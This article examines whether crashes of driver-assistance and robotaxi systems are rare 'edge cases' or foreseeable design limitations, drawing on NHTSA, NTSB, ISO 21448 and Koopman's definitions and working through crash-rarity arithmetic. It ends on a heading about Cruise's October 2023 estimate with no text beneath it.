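# Are automated driving crashes really long-tail edge cases?

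## Automated driving systems and the dispute over their crashes

When a car under automated control hits a fire truck stopped in its lane, one observer calls the crash a freak case that nobody could have planned for, while another replies that fire trucks stop on roads every day.

The two sides may agree on every fact of a crash but disagree about whether the engineers lacked experience of an odd situation or released a product with a gap they could have foreseen. Such odd situations are usually called "edge cases", a loose term for situations that are extreme, rare on the road, or scarce in the data behind a system. In *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, Small (2026) cites New York Times reporting that at least two driverless Waymo taxis drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, and writes that Waymo calls such moments edge cases. Fireworks are highly predictable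 on the Fourth of July, but few cars ever drive over a lit one. On July 8, the US vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, rejected the label for another group of incidents, writing to developers that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026).

### Who has to catch the error

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, and US regulators use the same scheme. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* divides the work roughly as follows.

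| Level | What the system does | Who must catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must watch the road throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | The system, with a driver ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits | The system |
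| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | The system |

The dispute mostly concerns Levels 2 and 4. Level 2 is driver assistance, and more than half of the 2023 model-year vehicles sold in the United States had it, according to a letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey (2024). Level 4 is an automated driving system, a term that NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also applies to Levels 3 and 5. Consumers cannot buy a Level 4 car but can ride in one as a robotaxi. Waymo, the largest US operator, had driverless service in 11 US cities by July 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

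An automation level describes how the driver and the system are meant to share the driving, regardless of what people do in practice. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, in its 2018 edition, gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on, and who still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A Level 2 car therefore hits a fire truck only after both the software and the driver have failed. When a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, struck a fire truck in Culver City, California, in 2018, federal investigators cited both the driver's inattention and a design that let him disengage from driving. Tesla responded that the system repeatedly reminds drivers that they remain responsible, Fortune (2019) reported.

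A Level 4 developer cannot make that reply, because no one in the car is responsible for braking. The 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* makes crash avoidance one of the system's own functions at Levels 3 to 5. Robotaxi companies do employ remote assistants, who answer a car's requests for guidance. But the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points out that the software must first detect that it needs help, and that the assistant may then need tens of seconds to understand the scene. A car approaching a stopped truck at highway speed has about three seconds to respond.

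### From sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph towards a fire truck stopped diagonally across the lane with its lights flashing. The driving system must complete a series of steps to detect the truck and brake, and a fault in any of them can cause the same crash.

An automated driving system starts by sensing its surroundings. A camera records colour, lettering and flashing lamps, but software has to infer distance from the image. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and closing speed directly, in darkness as well as daylight. But it captures shape only coarsely, and the echo from a stopped truck can resemble one from an overhead sign or a bridge. To keep cars from braking for every bridge, engineers have often had their software discount stationary echoes. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It captures shape and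 distance well, though heavy rain, fog or smoke can degrade it. Autopilot in the Culver City Tesla used a forward camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Many robotaxis combine cameras, radar and lidar with a detailed stored map.

The software next detects that something occupies a patch of road and classifies it with a label such as "truck" or "pedestrian". It typically attaches a confidence score to each result, and engineers choose how high the score must be before the car acts on it. Lowering this threshold makes the car miss fewer real obstacles but brake more often for shadows and road signs. The choice is harder when an object has an awkward outline, such as a truck at an angle, which shows neither a normal rear nor a normal side. Automatic emergency braking on the Culver City car acted only if the radar and the camera agreed. Tesla told investigators that complex or unusual vehicle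 shapes could delay or prevent classification, according to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019).

Tracking links detections over time, so the software treats a series of readings as one truck with a position and a speed. Trackers commonly need several consistent readings before they confirm an object, which guards against false alarms but delays confirmation. If a van ahead hides the truck and then changes lanes, the software starts tracking the truck late.

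Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A parked fire truck will stay where it is, but the firefighters around it may move, and software that has labelled the truck as ordinary slow traffic may forecast that it will move off.

Planning then selects a path and a speed, which may mean braking, changing lanes, or carrying on. Some driver assistance designs keep this step very simple. The cruise control in the Culver City car held a time gap behind any vehicle it detected ahead in the lane, and otherwise returned to the speed the driver had set. A controller like that responds to an undetected fire truck the same way it responds to an empty lane.

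At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres each second. If the earlier steps take half a second and the car then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs roughly 75 metres to stop. If the van hides the truck until the car is 50 metres from it, a car that only brakes will still hit the truck at about 42 mph, even if it detects the truck perfectly from then on. A longer following distance, a lower speed or a swerve could change the result, but the planner has to choose the first two before the truck comes into view.

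Some systems use an end-to-end design instead of separate software for each of these steps. Engineers train one large network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Jeremy Carlson, who leads autonomous driving research at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that this approach helps cars handle scenes they have never encountered. Koopman, however, suspects that once such a network has learned a bad behaviour, engineers may struggle to find the training data that will remove it.

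### Training data and the operational design domain

Programmers write some of this software by hand and train the rest. To train a network that recognises trucks, engineers run it on many recorded images in which people have marked the trucks, and a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the marks. The trained network reflects the statistics of those images. It is not guaranteed to produce a sensible output for an input that resembles none of them.

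Koopman illustrates this with road wetness. A developer collects data on dry days and rainy days, and the examples form two clusters. A damp road after rain falls between them, and the system may treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the data provide no basis for any response. The gaps can be mundane. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included neither rain nor construction zones.

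Familiar things in an unfamiliar combination cause a subtler problem. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow".

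Collecting more miles fills such gaps slowly. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said at a trade show in early 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data from its fleet was helpful, Tech Brew reported. Motional built software to search its recordings for the useful part. Developers also simulate scenes such as dangerous weather or broken traffic equipment.

The conditions the data should cover depend on where the car will drive. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* says one feature might be for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Operators of Level 4 cars can enforce the boundary with a geofence, a digital limit on where the system will run. Many Level 2 cars have no such limit.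 The Office of Senator Markey noted that some of their systems are for highways without cross-traffic, yet nothing stops a driver from switching them on in a city street.

A crash outside the domain raises the question of why the car allowed the system to operate there. That question doesn't apply inside the domain, where the developer has already declared the conditions suitable. Tesla considered divided highways like the one in Culver City suitable for Autopilot. Domains usually describe conditions and don't list most objects, but a domain that includes highways also includes the fire trucks that stop on them.

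### Investigators, regulators and recalls

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines a probable cause and issues safety recommendations. It does not assign fault or legal liability, and it cannot order a manufacturer to change a car. NHTSA, the regulator, writes vehicle safety standards, requires companies to report certain crashes, investigates possible defects and enforces the duty to recall unsafe vehicles.

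The law treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so the recall duty covers code. In a software recall, the manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and repairs it with an update, often over the air. In 2021 Tesla updated Autopilot to better recognise parked emergency vehicles but filed no recall, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) reported. NHTSA (2021) replied that an over-the-air update that mitigates a safety defect requires a recall notice. Waymo has since filed such notices for its robotaxis, including two in 2026, which appear in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

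### The two positions

Regulators and safety engineers tend to attribute these crashes to known design limitations, meaning situations a system cannot handle because of how it was specified, built or equipped. They point out that the scenes are ordinary. Fire trucks stop in traffic lanes, trailers cross highways and pedestrians step out between crosswalks, all within the conditions for which developers release their systems, and an engineer could have listed these situations before the first car was sold. Sometimes the manufacturer has already described the weakness in the owner's manual. On this view, a collision with a stopped truck results from a decision about sensors, testing or permitted roads, and the people who made that decision should be held responsible. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA called the failure to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term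 from the safety standard ISO 21448 for a shortfall that can cause harm although nothing has broken. Those who take this view also distrust terms such as "edge case". Koopman complains that public relations departments use it as a "deflection excuse", and in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* objects to companies that imply they were not at fault by calling a crash physically unavoidable.

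Developers and machine-learning researchers more often attribute the difficulty to the configuration, meaning the scene in all its detail. They grant that fire trucks are common but answer that the car met one truck at one angle, in a certain light, behind a van that moved away at a bad moment, and that this arrangement may have occurred nowhere in millions of recorded miles. Each such arrangement is rare, but there are so many that a large fleet keeps meeting new ones, which is what "the long tail" means. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every case "doesn't work very well", and that a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education copes better because the teenager can reason through an unfamiliar scene. Tech Brew also noted that many mishaps, including Waymo's trouble around school buses, do not count as edge cases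 because they are relatively common. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of driverless-car hype, also holds this position. He argued in Communications of the ACM that nobody can list all the odd things that happen on roads and that nobody had yet built a car able to deal with that fact. Koopman agrees with much of this too, despite his complaint about deflection, and he doubts that developers will solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future. If this position is right, fixing how the cars respond to stopped fire trucks removes one hazard but leaves them about as exposed to the next unfamiliar arrangement.

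## What "edge case", "long tail" and "design limitation" mean

In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA denied both that emergency scenes are rare and that they are extreme. These are separate claims, since a blizzard in Minnesota is extreme but comes every winter, and a wedding party crossing a freeway on foot at noon is rare but involves no extreme conditions. Engineers who train driving software often use "edge case" in a third sense, to mean a situation the software had too few examples of, however common it is on the road. A company and its critics can therefore both be right when they disagree about whether a crash was an edge case.

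### Extreme values and corner cases

In general engineering, an edge case is a problem at the limit of an operating range, such as a lift that stalls only under its maximum load. In driving, the range is that of a scene parameter, such as the rate of rainfall or the height of the sun. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the vocabulary of Britain's national standards body, defines the term as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". BSI's first version, from January 2020, covered scenarios in which extreme or rare conditions challenged the system. Under the current wording, a rare value is an edge case even if the car handles it with no trouble.

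A value can also lie at a boundary without being rare. A stopped fire truck has a speed of zero, the lowest possible, and radar software that discounts stationary echoes goes wrong at that speed. Presenters at a 2021 workshop (Connected Automated Driving, 2021) raised the same problem with heavy rain, which may mark the edge of an operational design domain but is not unusual. They noted that a developer could eliminate every edge case involving pedestrians by specifying the system for empty roads only, and that an edge case for lidar may not be one for radar. Whether something is an edge case in this sense therefore depends partly on the equipment and on the operating limits the developer chose.

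BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more parameter values. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, give the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers ought to expect each of these conditions, and only the combination might be rare. They would also call it an edge case only if the combination affected the system in a new way that required special design work. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, so *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey of the field, covers both.

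### Rare situations and the long tail

Koopman, Kane and Black define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention for the car to handle it safely. The situation is rare only in a relative sense, because it happens often enough across a full-sized fleet to cause trouble, but the designers have not captured it in their requirements. Once they identify and handle it, it is no longer an edge case. The 2024 survey uses a similar definition but also includes novel situations, such as electric scooters when they first appeared on the streets.

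News coverage mostly uses "edge case" to mean a rare situation, which is why Tech Brew didn't count Waymo's trouble with school buses as one. Those failures also cast doubt on Koopman, Kane and Black's 2019 assumption that designers would identify any difficult combination of conditions that occurs frequently.

Rare events can still be foreseeable. The same three authors point out that unusual events often affect many cars in a fleet at once. Pedestrians look strange at Halloween and Mardi Gras, and a blizzard or wildfire affects every car in a region. As with the July 4 fireworks, an operator that calls a holiday event rare still has to explain why it didn't prepare for a date it knew in advance.

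The long tail is all the rare situations taken together. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) notes that the term has no clear definition and usually refers to a seemingly endless supply of unlikely but safety-critical scenarios. Koopman explains it with Powerball, an American lottery. Suppose a researcher records the results of a million tickets to learn what the lottery pays. The record looks like ample data, and it may well include a $50,000 prize. But the odds of the grand prize, the most important outcome, are 1 in 292,201,338, so the chance that the record includes one is only about 0.3%.

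Severe crashes are like a lottery jackpot in reverse, very rare per mile and very harmful. Koopman estimates that a driver's chance of dying in a crash on any given mile is about the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets.

The lottery analogy covers only part of the idea. A lottery has one grand prize and a published list of payouts, whereas roads produce a huge number of different rare events that nobody has fully listed. Each of these events is probably absent from the training data, and their combined risk is too large to ignore.

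An "edge case" is a single situation, while "long tail" describes how all situations are distributed. Narrowing the operational design domain does not remove the tail. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds driving simulations from dashcam videos, describes a heavy tail even within a fixed domain, where each extra hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenarios and rare events become steadily more expensive to collect. Its examples of rarity include debris, animals, vehicles on the wrong side of the road, rain and fog, and it uses road work zones as a representative test. Most commuters would find rain and road works familiar, so the rare cases must be narrower than "rain" and "road works" suggest.

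Developers stretch the term in a different way. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driving-system supplier Mobileye, applies it to "unusual or uncertain scenarios". This phrase combines how unusual the situation on the road is with, presumably, how uncertain the software is about it.

### Gaps in the training data

By July 2026 Koopman had dropped rarity as a requirement and proposed defining edge cases as "things under-represented (or entirely missing) in the training data". These may be rare objects, rare events or rare combinations of common things, or common objects that were absent where the developer collected its data. In the conference talk *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) says it is irrelevant whether people think a situation is rare or extreme.

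His examples of a damp road and a frozen road both fit this definition, but engineers would need to address them differently. The damp road falls between two training clusters. It may need its own response, or it may belong to a missing cluster of damp roads without active rain. The frozen road is an outlier, so engineers need new data to address it.

Yellow rain clothing is a better test of the definition because the scene is ordinary. Koopman suggests that a system without raincoats in its data may classify anything yellow as a road sign. Other common things can also be missing. Data collected in winter can lack shorts and ice cream trucks, and data from cars that avoid construction zones can lack high-visibility vests. In the talk he adds a pedestrian who is standing but travelling at 20 mph, whom a human driver would presumably recognize as someone on a scooter.

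A scene that people drive past every day can therefore be an edge case for the machine. Anyone can estimate how often fire trucks stop in traffic lanes, but only people with access to the developer's data can check the label by finding out how many stopped fire trucks the network trained on.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give a formal version of much the same idea, though they call it a corner case. Let x be a new sensor reading and y its correct label. The pair is a corner case if and only if

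P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training examples. The probability may be close to zero because the object is new, like an aeroplane in a set of street scenes, or because the whole image has changed, as it does in fog. Adding the missing examples ends the status, so a network trained on fog no longer has fog as a corner case.

Schmidt and colleagues object to older definitions because researchers based them on lists of scenes that humans find difficult. One earlier work classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams.

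### Out-of-distribution inputs

Machine-learning researchers often describe such a gap as "out-of-distribution", a term that is less exact than it sounds. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that the field has no agreed definition and that people blame failures on such data "in a catch-all manner". *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) counts a point as out-of-distribution if its probability under the training distribution falls below a small threshold ε, which someone still has to choose.

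Sinha and colleagues distinguish two problems that go by the same name. The first is distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ as a whole from the conditions of training, as when an operator flies a drone at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The second is that a particular model may not handle a particular input competently. This can happen without any shift, because a finite training sample leaves out some of the rare inputs in the distribution it came from.

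Koopman illustrates the same distinction with pavement that is slippery on a dry day, perhaps from spilled oil. This is a legitimate part of ordinary driving but too rare to have entered the training data, so it is under-represented without being strictly out-of-distribution. Rain is both under-represented and out-of-distribution for a car trained only in sunshine.

The choice of reference point also affects what a developer has to answer for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the domain but outside what the model has learned. Of the two, the developer undertook to handle only the European sign.

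A software system's uncertainty about an input is not enough to establish whether the input is an edge case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors test whether an input produces unusual internal features or unconfident predictions, and that these tests sometimes give the wrong answer about whether the input came from a different distribution from the training data.

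### Is every mistake an edge case?

Koopman extends his definition to say that if an automated car with no equipment defect makes a mistake, it has "by definition" encountered an edge case, something it was under-trained on. He expects objections and thinks they are really about whether developers can improve the training. But the claim has a more basic problem, which depends on how one reads "under-trained".

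"Edge case" may simply mean a mistake that the training did not prevent. In that sense, the term applies to any crash in which the software erred and nothing was broken. That includes the crashes involving the fire truck, the crossing trailer and the pedestrian, but it would also include one in which a car ran a plain red light on a sunny afternoon. A company that used the term this way would be admitting only that its car had made a mistake, which doesn't distinguish the crash from the others or give anyone a reason to excuse it.

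Koopman might accept that result. He wants to stop companies from using the label to dismiss crashes, and he treats whether the developer should have dealt with the situation beforehand as a legitimate but separate question. But the label then no longer explains a crash, because the crash is the only evidence of the under-training that is supposed to have caused it.

Alternatively, "under-trained" may be a factual claim that someone could check against the training data. In that sense the claim is informative, but it is not true of every mistake.

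Specification errors are the clearest exception. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an adaptive cruise control with an incomplete specification of following distance, which leaves the car too close to the vehicle ahead. More pictures of vehicles would not fix that. The cruise control in the Culver City Tesla returned to its set speed whenever it detected nothing in the lane. More pictures would not have changed that rule either, although better detection might have kept it from causing harm.

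Sensors also limit what an automated car can handle. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that some cases, such as a mostly hidden pedestrian, are inherently hard, and that a system with only one type of sensor may be unable to learn them. Schmidt and colleagues similarly set aside scenes in which a pedestrian jumps out from behind a car. Such scenes can appear in the training data and still end in a collision. A car needs to drive slowly past parked vehicles in case a child appears. A learned planner might pick up this habit from data, so some of these cases could fairly fit Koopman's account. That account does not cover a sensor whose range is too short for the car's speed, because training cannot extend the range. Nor is the short range an equipment defect, since the sensor is working as designed.

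Engineers can have the right examples and still build a model that fails to learn from them. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector that never learned one particular sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. They classify this separately from a shortage of data.

Planning errors are harder to classify. *C-TRAIL* (2026) presents a research planner that uses a language model, and analyses the planner's failures. In 47.7% of them, the planner had rated conflicting actions about equally, and in one such case it chose to accelerate with a vehicle directly ahead. In other failures, the language model output the correct manoeuvre, such as a left turn, but the software converted it into a different action, such as idling. Such conversion errors are hard to describe as a gap in training, because the model's decision was correct. These results come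 from an experimental planner and don't show how often robotaxis fail in these ways.

Koopman partly answers this in his talk, where he describes an edge case as something "insufficiently addressed in training". That covers more than missing data and would include the badly tuned sign detector. It would also cover more of the faults in an end-to-end system, which has fewer hand-written rules that could cause them. It still leaves out the sensor's range and the specified following distance. Koopman also cites a Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If extra examples did not fix the fault, a shortage of examples was probably not the only cause.

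*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that a rare case need not be difficult, even if it never came up during development. Under-representation in the training data is one common cause of mistakes, but anyone who blames a crash on it should have evidence about that data.

### Design limitations and functional insufficiencies

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) defined an edge case more broadly, as a situation that unexpectedly triggers a flaw in the system's requirements, design or implementation. Their definition combines an event in the world with a weakness in the system, and ISO 21448 has a term for each.

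The weakness is a functional insufficiency, which ISO divides into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developer specified, such as leaving out an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or the available computing power. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic and software faults, which make a system depart from its intended behaviour.

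The event is a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in the scene that sets off the insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

In its boundary and rarity senses, "edge case" describes the trigger of a crash, while "design limitation" describes the weakness that the trigger exposes. A single crash can involve both, and much of the disagreement over the terms comes from treating them as competing explanations. For example, a fire truck at a strange angle may be a rare trigger, and the limitation it exposes may be a braking system that acts only when radar and camera agree. How rare the angle was and whether the system has that limitation are separate questions.

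The training sense overlaps even more with design limitation. ISO 21448 explicitly covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, so a training gap that leads to harm is a functional insufficiency. A company cannot use "edge case" in this sense to deny that its system had a design limitation.

A driver-assistance crash can involve two weaknesses at once. ISO describes a Level 2 highway system with a camera that monitors the driver. One condition makes the car follow the wrong path, and another stops the camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. The first condition might be very rare and the second ordinary, such as the driver wearing sunglasses. Calling the whole crash rare would then hide the weakness that was easier to foresee.

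"Functional insufficiency" is open to some of the same criticism as Koopman's definition. ISO defines the term partly by its effects, calling an insufficiency "potential" until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. An investigator will almost always find a functional insufficiency after a crash in which the system behaved dangerously and nothing was broken. But the term is more useful than Koopman's definition because the investigator has to identify which element fell short and which condition triggered it, and other engineers can check both. "Design limitation" is slightly broader, since a limitation may be harmless. For example, a robotaxi that cannot drive in snow has a design limitation, but it poses no hazard if it stays in its depot when snow falls.

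ISO also notes that an insufficiency may be known or unknown at a given time. Critics who blame a "known design limitation" are therefore claiming both that the limitation existed and that the developer knew about it. The crash itself may be strong evidence that the limitation existed, but showing that the developer knew about it takes other evidence, such as a manual, a test result or a report of an earlier incident.

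The five invented scenes below show that one of these terms can apply when another doesn't. Each scene takes place within the car's operational design domain, with nothing broken, and "out-of-distribution" is used strictly to mean a shift between the conditions of training and those of use. If every mistake were an edge case by definition, the van and fog scenes would both count as edge cases, despite ample training.

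| Scene | Value at a boundary | Rare on roads (in the long tail) | Under-represented in training | Corner case | Out-of-distribution | Design limitation and functional insufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary rain, a car trained only on dry days hits a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in performance: it does not detect the person |
| A van brakes in normal traffic, and a car trained on thousands of such stops hits it because the specified following gap is too short | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, in specification: the gap |
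| Fog cuts visibility to 60 metres, the least the domain allows and a weekly event on this route; a car trained on such fog, at its permitted 65 mph, cannot stop for a queue | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, in specification: the permitted speed |
| A pale trailer crosses a wet road under a low sun; the training data contain plenty of each but never all three together, and the car does not brake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in performance: it does not recognise the trailer |
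| An ostrich runs into the street; the car has never trained on one but detects an obstacle and stops | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | None shown |

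## How the rarity of a crash depends on its description

How rare a particular crash is on the road depends on how much of its detail is included. Government crash counts make this meaning of rarity seem the easiest to check, and US records show that stopped vehicles, crossing traffic and pedestrians away from intersections are each involved in many crashes.

### How often the three scene types end in a crash

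Collisions with stopped vehicles are the best documented. In *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles*, Wang (2019) sorted police-reported US crashes from 2011 to 2015 by what the vehicles were doing just before impact. In an average year, passenger vehicles ran into a stopped vehicle ahead 1,099,868 times. Those collisions made up 19% of the 5.80 million crashes but caused only 474 of the 33,477 deaths, or 1.4%. The proportions seem to have stayed similar since. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2022) reports that rear-end crashes of all kinds were about a third of police-reported crashes in 2019, and that in roughly 80% of them a vehicle going straight hit one that was stopped or slower.

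In 2024, the latest year with figures, 7,080 pedestrians died. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) reports that 73% of them, about 5,200 people, died away from intersections and 18% died at intersections. The rest died in places such as road shoulders, driveways and bicycle lanes. The 73% figure only approximates the share who died outside a crosswalk, because some crosswalks are mid-block and some people cross at intersections without using the crosswalk. The count also includes people who were walking along the road or lying in it.

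Crossing trailers are harder to count, because crash typologies tend to classify crashes more by how vehicles moved than by what kind of vehicles they were. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) defines 36 scenarios in nine groups. One group, "crossing paths", can include both cars and tractor-trailers. An older federal study of more than 5,000 crashes, reported by ABC7 News, found that 36% involved a vehicle crossing or turning at an intersection. That figure shows that crossing traffic is ordinary, but trailers account for an unknown part of it.

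### From crashes to encounters

A share of crashes is not a rate of encounters. The two are related by a simple product:

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × chance of a crash in each encounter

Suppose drivers meet a queue of stopped traffic every 10 miles and hit it once in 100 million encounters. Suppose they also meet a mattress in the lane every 100,000 miles and crash once in 10,000 encounters. Each would lead to one crash per billion miles, so the two would appear equally often in crash statistics, even though drivers meet the queue 10,000 times as often as the mattress.

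Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so Wang's figure of 1.1 million collisions with stopped vehicles comes to about one every 2.7 million miles. Most drivers approach a stopped vehicle on nearly every trip. This situation leads to many crashes because it is so common, even though drivers handle it well almost every time.

The chance of a crash in each encounter also depends on whether a person or software is driving. People often hit stopped cars because they are looking elsewhere. Software doesn't get distracted, but it may discount the radar echo from a stationary truck that any attentive person would recognise. Automated vehicles can therefore crash often in situations where people rarely do, and human crash statistics cannot rule that out.

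Robotaxi figures often omit the number of encounters too. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes fire department reports of about 60 incidents in San Francisco in 2023, in which Waymo and Cruise cars blocked fire trucks, drove over hoses or otherwise got in the way. The two fleets had driven more than 4 million miles in the city that year, so there was less than one incident per 60,000 miles. According to the article, the cars must have encountered ambulances and fire trucks far more often than that. Without a count of those encounters, nobody can tell whether the cars went wrong in one out of ten or one out of a thousand.

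### The reference class problem

Even with a complete log of encounters, someone would still have to decide which encounters count as the same kind. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* traces to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. To estimate an event's probability from frequencies, someone has to place it in a class of similar events and count how often the outcome occurs in that class. But every event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency.

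An insurer who wants to know the chance that a certain man of 50 will die this year can look up the death rate for men of 50, for smokers of 50, or for smokers of 50 who run marathons. These rates differ, and each is correct for its class, but the insurer has no way to derive from them a single probability that belongs to the man himself.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible for insurance, where a narrow class may still contain thousands of people. For crashes, the data soon run out, because each added detail excludes most of the remaining events. If the description includes the licence plates and the exact second, the crash has happened only once, but so has every uneventful trip described that way. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that a class narrowed to a single member loses the generality that made it a class. Every crash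 is unprecedented when described in that much detail, so calling one unprecedented doesn't distinguish it from the others.

Collecting more data does not settle which description of a crash to use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Writing about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations count. A crash investigator must likewise decide whether the angle of the truck and the state of the light count.

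Small choices of this kind already change the official numbers a lot. In *Improving the safety relevance of automatic emergency braking testing programs* (2022), David Kidd of IIHS looked at crashes in which a vehicle going straight hit a stopped or decelerating one. On roads with limits of 25 mph or less, these were 3% of all rear-end crashes, and on roads with limits of 35 to 45 mph, they were 36%. A speaker could therefore make the same scene sound marginal or routine by choosing which figure to quote.

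Totals for the same years can differ just as much. Kidd counted 4,285 fatal rear-end crashes from 2016 to 2019, or about 1,070 a year. For the same period, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), a proposal to require automatic emergency braking, gives an annual average of 394 deaths in rear-impact crashes involving light vehicles. NHTSA left several kinds of crash out of its benefit calculations, including those into the back of heavy vehicles, which probably explains part of the gap. If so, Kidd's total would include a fatal collision with a fire truck that NHTSA's would omit.

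### How a common scene becomes a one-in-a-million scene

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once per 1,000 miles. A tenth of those vehicles are emergency vehicles. A tenth of the emergency vehicles come into view only when the car ahead changes lane, and a tenth of those sudden appearances happen in poor light. One driver covers 10,000 miles a year, and a robotaxi fleet covers two million miles a week.

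| Description of the scene | Average distance between encounters | One driver meets it | The fleet meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle in the lane | 1,000 miles | 10 times a year | 2,000 times a week |
| The vehicle is an emergency vehicle | 10,000 miles | Once a year | 200 times a week |
| It appears when the car ahead changes lane | 100,000 miles | Once in 10 years | 20 times a week |
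| The light is also poor | 1 million miles | Once in 100 years | Twice a week |

All four rows can describe the same event. A company that says its car met a one-in-a-million scene and a critic who says that cars meet stopped vehicles every day are both telling the truth. Neither statement gives the chance that the car will crash again.

The last row also shows why a developer might never see the scene in testing and then see it regularly in service. If encounters occur independently at a steady rate, a million-mile test programme has about a 37% chance of missing the scene. The fleet in the example would meet it roughly 100 times a year, with only about a 14% chance of going a given week without it.

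Adding detail to the description of a crash makes matching scenes rarer but doesn't make the car any safer. Suppose the software never recognises a stopped emergency vehicle, whatever the light or the behaviour of the car ahead. Investigators could truthfully describe one of the resulting crashes as a one-in-a-million scene, and the next, in daylight with an open view, as some other narrowly defined scene. The fleet would still face the hazard 200 times a week. A risk estimate based on the rarity of each full description would be too low by a factor of 100 in the million-mile case.

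Each tenth in the example is a fraction of the cases in the row above it. People who estimate rarity by multiplying often use overall fractions instead, and their estimates can be badly wrong when the details tend to occur together. If emergency vehicles stop mostly at night, poor light might apply to half of the sudden appearances rather than a tenth, and the fleet would meet the full scene ten times a week. Details also overlap in the real pedestrian figures for 2024, where 73% of deaths occurred away from intersections and 76% occurred in the dark, so at least about 49% must have involved both. Most pedestrian deaths happen at night, so adding "at night" to the description of one makes it sound more unusual than it is.

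### Cruise's estimate after the October 2023 crash

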